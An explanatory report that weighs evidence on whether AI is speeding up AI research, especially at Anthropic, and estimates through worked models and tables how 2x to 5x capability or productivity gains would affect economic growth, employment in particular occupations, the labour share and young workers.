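Other causes probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier AECI trend of about 13.6 points a year, which is roughly five months of extra progress. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend.

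In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a jump in computing power that Anthropic could not repeat. Newer models have weakened that explanation. Mowshowitz writes that the unreleased models no longer fit a pattern of a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, although someone looking only at released models could still argue for it.

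### Why a twelvefold gain is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The answers came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's speed differs from the whole company's.

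If AI makes half of an engineer's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Research at the engineer's company speeds up by even less if experiments still have to wait for chips.

People may also mistake doing more work for producing more value. An engineer who makes twelve charts in the time one used to take is twelve times as fast, but eleven of the charts may be of little use. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey of technical workers.

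Some software developers in METR's research have claimed very large speed-ups, but METR (2026) warns that such self-reports were unreliable in an earlier experiment.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher became more than twice as productive from coding agents alone. In a simplified model where coding accounts for a third of research and the rest stays the same, an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by the cube root of 8, which is 2.

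Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that code has not become more verbose. If half of the new code were padding, the useful amount would have grown only fourfold, and the same model would give an estimate of 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, and that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at the company.

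These figures are consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but also with a smaller increase. They are not enough to determine the size of the acceleration without the benchmark data.

### Anthropic's risk reports and automation index

Anthropic's formal risk assessments have been more cautious than its staff polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The report's argument also omitted the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

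Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. Such tests may still show that a model is capable, but they can't measure how much more capable the next one is.

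In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the stronger view of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic appears to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

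An assessment of low risk and an early warning can both be correct, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company crosses it while there is still time to act.

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research AI leads. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year.

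That forecast extends a trend of only a few months, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also measures the share of research that AI leads, not how much faster the research goes. If AI takes over the easiest tasks first, its share can rise quickly while people still do the tasks that determine the overall pace.

McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to quantify. He has promised a separate report on the company's pace of progress, including where it stands relative to its own policy. That report will be more useful if it includes the evidence missing from METR's public version.

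### Measurements that show steady progress

Epoch's public index, the ECI, shows an earlier acceleration, around April 2024. Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after that date, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster than the recent trend but far from double it.

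Epoch AI has also tried to identify what changed in 2024. On three of the four measures it examined, the data fit best with one trend for earlier kinds of model and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress at two to three times the earlier rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that several other curves fit the individual measures well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

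Google DeepMind also found steady growth on its own index, in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. Like Anthropic's figures, this is a company's measurement of its own models. The result suggests that having capable AI systems is not enough to double a company's rate of progress, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration isn't real.

Naam pointed out that in OpenAI's data on real research tasks, the length of task its models complete reliably has grown far more slowly than METR's benchmark would predict. OpenAI still announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

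Kirgis and colleagues tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and later asked those papers' authors to judge the results. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

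Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the test covers work that the AECI largely leaves out, such as deciding what evidence would answer an open question and whether the result is worth publishing.

### How these findings fit together

Epoch's index covers models that outsiders can test, while METR's main estimate also includes some that they can't. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Public scores could therefore lag behind Anthropic's progress.

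A fixed delay between training and release would hide an acceleration only temporarily. If Anthropic releases models as capable as its internal ones, the scores of its public models should also begin to rise faster. If it keeps its best models for internal use, public indexes could keep showing steady progress while research inside the company speeds up.

The measurements also cover different companies. Suppose Anthropic and the leading company each usually gain 14 points a year, and Anthropic starts a year ten points behind. If Anthropic gains 24 points that year and the leader gains 14, Anthropic catches up. Its pace is then about 1.7 times its old one, but the best score in the industry has not accelerated. This may be one reason METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers.

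Combining companies can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an industry's growth can accelerate even when no single company's does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

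Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between AI helping people with research and AI doing it alone. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

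A researcher who chooses good experiments and gives the rest of the work to AI might make progress twice as fast. The same AI could fail if it also had to choose the experiments, as the agents did in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI's results may have a similar explanation, because a system that needs occasional help can save a researcher many hours even if it can't reliably complete a long task.

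These explanations show that the findings can all be true, but they don't prove that Anthropic's pace has doubled. The case for an acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, though the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The case for a similar acceleration across the industry is much weaker.

### A single step or a continuing acceleration

METR's factor of 1.9 compares average progress before and after October 2025. It could come from a single jump, a lasting change to a faster pace, or a pace that keeps increasing. The table uses illustrative figures to show how these three cases would differ if the index had been rising by 14 points a year and then rose by 27 points in the year to October 2026.

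| Points gained since October 2025 | By October 2026 | By April 2027 | By October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 13 points, then the old pace | 27 | 34 | 41 |
| Lasting pace of 27 points a year | 27 | 41 | 54 |
| Pace that keeps increasing* | 27 | 50 | 80 |

*The pace starts at 14 points a year and rises steadily, reaching 40 after one year and 66 after two.

All three paths produce the same factor for the first year. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the slope of Anthropic's scores after the jump, using only models that finished training since mid-2026. They would have to include unreleased models and date each model by the end of its training. They would also have to use the same tasks throughout, and those tasks would need to be hard enough that the newest models could still improve on them.

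If the slope returns to about 14 points a year, the acceleration was mostly a one-time jump. If it holds steady at 27 points a year, that would mean a lasting increase, like the one Epoch found after reasoning models appeared. Only a slope that kept rising would show continuing acceleration. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further recently, but outsiders can't judge how strong those signs are because of Anthropic's redactions.

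METR also found no clear evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of these possible limits changed several times as it received more information. Even a lasting doubling would not show that AI research can sustain its own acceleration, because a feedback loop too weak to do so can still more than double the effect of human work.

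The slope would not show how much of the change was due to AI. Measuring that would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. Anthropic could run a small one by making AI agents available for a randomly chosen half of a set of comparable projects. The results would be more useful than another staff poll, although they would miss any benefit that appears only when a whole company reorganises around AI.

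Six months of new scores may not be enough to settle the question. By April 2027, the first two paths in the table would be only about seven points apart, and Claude Mythos Preview alone was almost six points above the earlier trend. By October 2027, they would be 13 points apart, a gap that a single unusual model would be much less likely to produce.

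## How much of a capability gain reaches the economy

Even if Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, a country's output per hour will not grow twice as fast. AI makes some work faster and leaves other work as it was, and most products need both. The effect on the economy depends on how much of the work AI speeds up and on how easily people can do without the rest.

### The adding-up rule

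Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to make its product, and AI makes 20 of those hours five times as productive. The 20 hours shrink to 4, the other 80 stay the same, and the product now takes 84 hours. The firm's productivity rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 84, or 1.19x. More generally, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as productive, and the rest neither changes nor has any substitute, then

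total gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

The rule works for a whole economy if *s* is the share of all working hours. If AI makes the affected work five times as productive, it has to cover 62.5% of all work to produce a twofold gain. A fivefold gain requires AI to cover more than 80% of all work, however much it speeds that work up, and 81% if it makes the work a hundred times as productive.

Further progress on the same work raises productivity much less. After the first improvement, the work that AI speeds up takes only 4 of the firm's 84 hours. Another fivefold improvement cuts those 4 hours to 0.8, which raises productivity by just 4%. The total gain cannot exceed 1.25x, because the other 80 hours remain. A much more capable AI system may therefore add little to output unless it also takes on new kinds of work.

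The calculation assumes that people spend the hours they save on the remaining work. If a firm's programmers can't do the work of its sales staff, some of the gain won't come until people retrain or change jobs.

### When people can substitute

The rule also assumes that every unit of output needs the same amount of each kind of work. In practice, people often use more of whatever becomes cheaper. If computer simulations became cheaper, a manufacturer might run more of them and build fewer prototypes.

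Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the relative use of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A fixed recipe has an elasticity of 0. For other values, apart from exactly 1, the rule becomes

total gain = (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the gain is *k* to the power *s*. For the firm, that is 5^0.2, or 1.38x instead of 1.19x.

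| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 20% of work becomes 5x as productive | Limit if that 20% takes no time at all | Share of work that must become 5x as productive for a 2x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19x | 1.25x | 62.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.22x | 1.35x | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.26x | 1.56x | 53% |
| 1 | 1.38x | None | 43% |
| 2 | 1.80x | None | 25% |

If the elasticity is below 1, the work AI does not do always limits total output. If it is 1 or higher, enough progress in a single field could in principle raise output without limit. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists forecast much slower growth than AI researchers largely because they consider such limits serious.

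### Jones's weak links

A weak link is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Charles Jones, who helped derive the earlier result on partly automated invention, bases his case for slow growth mainly on weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps.

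Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and accepts that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

Jones and Tonetti apply the argument to American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, a firm replaces workers with a machine once the machine can do the task at the same cost, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. Over 20 years, a 3-point difference compounds to a gain of about 1.8x on that task.

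They then estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Total factor productivity is the part of output that larger amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The estimate is consistent with the example of the firm, where a second improvement to the same 20 hours added almost nothing.

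Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation, but annual growth still reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, though growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

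These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they label the paper preliminary. Coey quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The historical finding that automating a wide range of tasks mattered more than improving the machines for a fixed set of tasks is more useful than any of the dates.

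### From more code to more useful software

Software should be one of the first industries to benefit, since programmers can use AI for much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it.

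The company set no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI tools. The researchers therefore consider their results an upper bound, not an estimate for the average firm.

In April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of the increase reflected changes across the whole company. After comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46x gain to AI, which is their main estimate. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the rest came as they used them more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

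Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the study does not measure what the additional code was worth.

Older code seems to have limited how much the company gained from AI. In parts of the codebase created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older parts, the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from no gain. A bank or government agency that relies on old software may therefore benefit less than this company did. But the newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

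Reviewing was another bottleneck. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The company responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. That figure would not reflect slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

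The company's experience partly supports Jones's argument, because faster coding created a bottleneck elsewhere. But within months the company had automated much of that bottleneck too. Forecasters who treat today's bottlenecks as permanent will underestimate the gain.

A 2x to 5x gain in productivity per hour doesn't account for the cost of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, one company's monthly spending on an AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. If a developer costs $10,000 a month, an extra $814 for AI reduces a 1.46x gain per developer to about 1.35x per dollar.

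*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked how much of the gain from AI coding tools reached finished software and its users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding coding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), and downloads did not rise correspondingly. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

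If coding made up 36% of the original work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed, the adding-up rule would produce a 1.3x gain in releases. That share is plausible, so the drop from a 180% gain to a 30% gain needs no special explanation. This check is rough because developers may also be saving their work in smaller steps or writing code that nobody releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well within the range where weak links limit the total.

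The lack of any rise in usage is harder to interpret. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace a worse one and benefit its users without raising total usage. App marketplaces also exclude most of the software that companies write for themselves.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. The data set *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small units of code) in the United States. The same research estimates that AI has increased code contributions by only 3.6%. If writing those functions had been 29% of all the work and AI had eliminated that work, output would have risen by 41%.

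### Adoption, profits and the delay after electrification

Most firms are at an earlier stage than the software company. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in *AI and Employment*, both in August 2026. This is quick growth, but a firm that uses AI for occasional emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

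In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. But profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

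Such a delay would fit the history of other technologies. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that technologies such as electrification and semiconductors had an average of 25 years of slow growth before they profoundly affected productivity. A similar delay starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would last until about 2047. Narayanan, whose "normal technology" argument also draws on electrification, expects decades of adaptation.

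The software company's experience suggests the wait could be shorter. It neared its target ten months after management committed to it, and unlike the factory owners, it didn't have to move machines or construct buildings. But it was unusually keen on AI and needed no outside permission. Hospitals, courts and construction firms are likely to take longer. The historical average of 25 years gives some reason to doubt a doubling by 2032, but it is weak evidence that one will happen in 2047.

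### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed forecasts of how AI progress will affect growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took an average of eight hours to complete.

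Participants forecast the American economy under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
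- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

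The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. The last column shows how much output would grow if the rate forecast for 2045–2049 lasted ten years.

| Group | Slow, 2025–2029 | Moderate, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Ten years at the 2045–2049 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.41x |
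| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 1.68x |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.48x |
| General public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 1.55x |

A doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year, and none of these median forecasts comes close to that, even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The combined median forecast of economists and AI experts for the rapid scenario is 4% a year around 2050, or 1.48x over a decade. Forecasts for labour productivity, which matters more directly for a 2x gain, are similar. In the rapid scenario, economists expect productivity to grow 3.2% a year around 2030 and 4% around 2050, while AI experts expect 5% around 2050.

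The 2045–2049 forecasts are a better guide to the effects of powerful AI than the 2025–2029 forecasts. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so much of the earlier period would pass before firms had access to it. By the late 2040s, firms would have had access for more than 15 years.

Participants do consider a doubling of output within ten years possible. For the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, the median economist gives a one-in-ten chance that annual growth will exceed 7%, a rate that would almost double output in a decade. The median AI expert gives the same chance to growth above 9.3%, and about a quarter of AI experts give 10% or more as their central forecast. At 10% a year, output would grow 2.6-fold in ten years.

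Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow and uneven spread of new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of energy and chips. The total gain also depends on how widely people use AI. The economists expect people to use generative AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. If AI made those hours five times as productive, the adding-up rule would give total gains of 1.09x and 1.24x. For 2050, they expect 62% in the rapid scenario, which would give about 2x. These figures leave out work that AI does without a person present, which could become the larger part.

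Other economists have estimated the effect from the tasks that current AI can do. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Even the highest of these, added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, gives only a 1.38x gain in ten years. These estimates are of little use for predicting the effect of AI that can do far more than the systems they were based on.

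The survey has weaknesses of its own. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 were in the final sample. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The survey's rapid scenario also falls far short of what people who expect a hard takeoff have in mind.

Still, the responses suggest that the dispute is about more than the speed of AI progress. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16% of the variation in economists' forecasts. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%, and most of the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagreed mainly about the AI, not the economics. The survey suggests the opposite, although two people who chose the same scenario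 may have imagined somewhat different AI systems.

### Models in which growth explodes

Some economic models predict growth far above anything in the survey. In ordinary growth theory, extra machines bring diminishing returns because somebody has to operate them. A second excavator is of little use to a firm with one driver. If AI and robots can also do the driver's work, this limit disappears, and twice as many machines can produce twice as much. In the simplest version,

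growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests a quarter of its output, each $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. With full automation, the economy grows at only 3.3% a year. If better designs double what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7%. If they double it again, growth reaches 28%. Explosive growth in this model therefore requires both full automation and technology that keeps improving.

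Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell, a co-author of the survey, reviewed models that combine the two. In Karger and colleagues' summary of that work, growth can keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research, because more output pays for more research and better ideas make capital more productive. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) adds that in Korinek and Trammell's analysis, this could continue only until something else, such as energy or land, became scarce.

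Models with these ingredients can produce very high growth rates. Davidson discussed growth of around 30% a year in his 2021 work for Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits and difficulty controlling AI could each prevent it.

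The assumption that robots take part is essential. Suppose half of all working hours require someone to be physically present, and AI takes over the other half entirely. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, productivity doubles and then stops rising. If robots later take over most of the physical work, so that people do only a fifth of the original work, the gain is 5x. At a tenth it is 10x, and at a hundredth it is 100x. Weak links therefore don't prevent a fivefold gain in the long run, but AI has to do most of the economy's work first, including physical work in kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

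It also matters whether high growth lasts. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Growth of 15% would produce a fourfold gain if it lasted ten years. But if cognitive work makes up 60% of all work, automating half of it would cover only 30% of the total. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, that could multiply productivity by at most 1.43. At 15% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about two and a half years and would need further automation to keep growing at the same rate.

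In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The software company's switch to automated review gives this objection some support, but that work took place entirely on a computer, and nothing comparable has yet happened across the physical economy.

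Even growth of 13% a year for a decade would bring a 3.4x gain, well within the 2x to 5x range. But for output per hour to double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2032, it would have to grow by an average of 12.2% a year, and Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches a rate close to that only around 2040.

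## What a 2x to 5x gain would change in work and pay

If an economy's productivity doubles, people can produce as much as before in half the time. Employment in an occupation depends on how much more of its work customers buy when that work gets cheaper, and total pay depends on how workers and the owners of machines divide the extra income. Doubled productivity therefore need not put half of workers out of a job or double everyone's pay.

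### Employment in one occupation

Suppose AI makes translators twice as productive while their hourly pay stays the same. A page then costs half as much to translate, and competition halves the price. There is work for more translators if customers then order three times as many pages, but for fewer if they order only 20% more.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. When productivity rises *k*-fold and the price falls in step, customers buy *k*^*e* times as much, but each unit takes only 1/*k* of the work. Therefore

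employment = starting level × *k*^(*e* − 1)

| Response of demand to price (*e*) | Employment after a 2x gain | Employment after a 5x gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −80% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −55% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +41% | +124% |

A fivefold gain could therefore shrink an occupation by more than half or more than double it.

The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that firms pass on all their savings. If productivity doubles, a firm with little competition might keep its price and take the savings as profit. Customers would then buy no more, and the firm would need half the staff. The second is that the occupation's pay is the whole cost of the product. Suppose programmers account for 40% of the cost of software. Doubling their productivity lowers the total cost by only 20%. Even with *e* at 1.5, customers buy just 40% more, and employment of programmers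 falls by 30%. Employment would hold steady only if *e* were about 3.

In another way, the formula is too pessimistic, because it describes a productivity gain in one occupation and no change in the rest of the economy. If productivity doubled everywhere, customers would have more income, and they would spend some of it on translation.

### Occupations that have shrunk and grown

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. Another study it cites found that writing jobs on one online platform fell 2% within four months and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2%. These figures fit a low *e* for writing and a high *e* for programming, but they don't measure either value. Companies were also hiring machine-learning programmers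 to build AI, which has little to do with the price of programming.

The effect is harder to find among translators as a whole. Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that labour statistics show no drop in translation work, and no big drop among customer service agents or programmers. Both observations could be right, since online platforms handle many short, standard jobs that customers can easily give to AI.

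Garicano also points out that a job includes more than its most automatable task. Radiologists spend about 30% of their time looking at scans. If AI made that part five times as fast, a radiologist's whole job would gain only about 1.3x under the adding-up rule. That smaller figure is the *k* in the employment formula.

Economists expect office support work to shrink first. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, participants ranked 43 occupation types by expected employment growth between 2025 and 2030. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, most economists expected declines for general and keyboard clerks and for customer service clerks. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, suggests that any decline in customer service has so far been limited to young workers. Employment of older customer service workers has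 stayed fairly stable or grown.

### Total pay and the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. Average pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so

new pay ÷ old pay = productivity gain × new labour share ÷ old labour share

Suppose workers start with 60% of national income and continue to work the same number of hours. If output doubles and their share falls to 50%, their total pay rises by 67%.

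| New labour share | Total pay after a 2x gain | Total pay after a 5x gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +100% | +400% |
| 50% | +67% | +317% |
| 40% | +33% | +233% |
| 30% | No change | +150% |
| 12% | −60% | No change |

Total pay falls only if the labour share drops below 30% after a twofold gain, or below 12% after a fivefold one. Either would be a very large change in how an economy divides its income. Even without such a change, owners' income could grow much faster than pay. In the example where total pay rises 67%, income from property and capital rises 150%.

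Shorter hours would also reduce the gain in total pay. If output per hour doubled while people worked a quarter fewer hours, output would rise 50%. If the labour share also fell from 60% to 50%, total pay would rise 25% and hourly pay 67%.

None of these totals describes a typical worker, because total pay can rise while most workers earn less. For example, 100 people who each earn $60,000 make $6 million altogether. If their total pay rises by 67% after inflation, to $10 million, but 60 of them earn 20% less than before, the other 40 share $7.1 million, or about $178,000 each.

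This could happen if AI greatly raised demand for some skills and made others common. The employment formula assumes constant wages, but if translators who lose their jobs compete for the remaining work, translators' pay will fall. Moving to a better-paid occupation may take years, and some people will never manage it. Cheaper goods benefit everyone who buys them, but they may do little to make up for a large loss of income.

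### Young workers since ChatGPT

The strongest evidence that AI already affects employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used ADP payroll records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which is based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. They compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

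Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%.

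The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs didn't rise, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes experience more valuable.

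They say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. In a simple comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. It is 15 points after adjusting for remote work, and 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The second adjustment is hard to interpret, because degree-level jobs may have weakened for another reason, or AI may be affecting them because they rely on formal education. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together leaves a gap of 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

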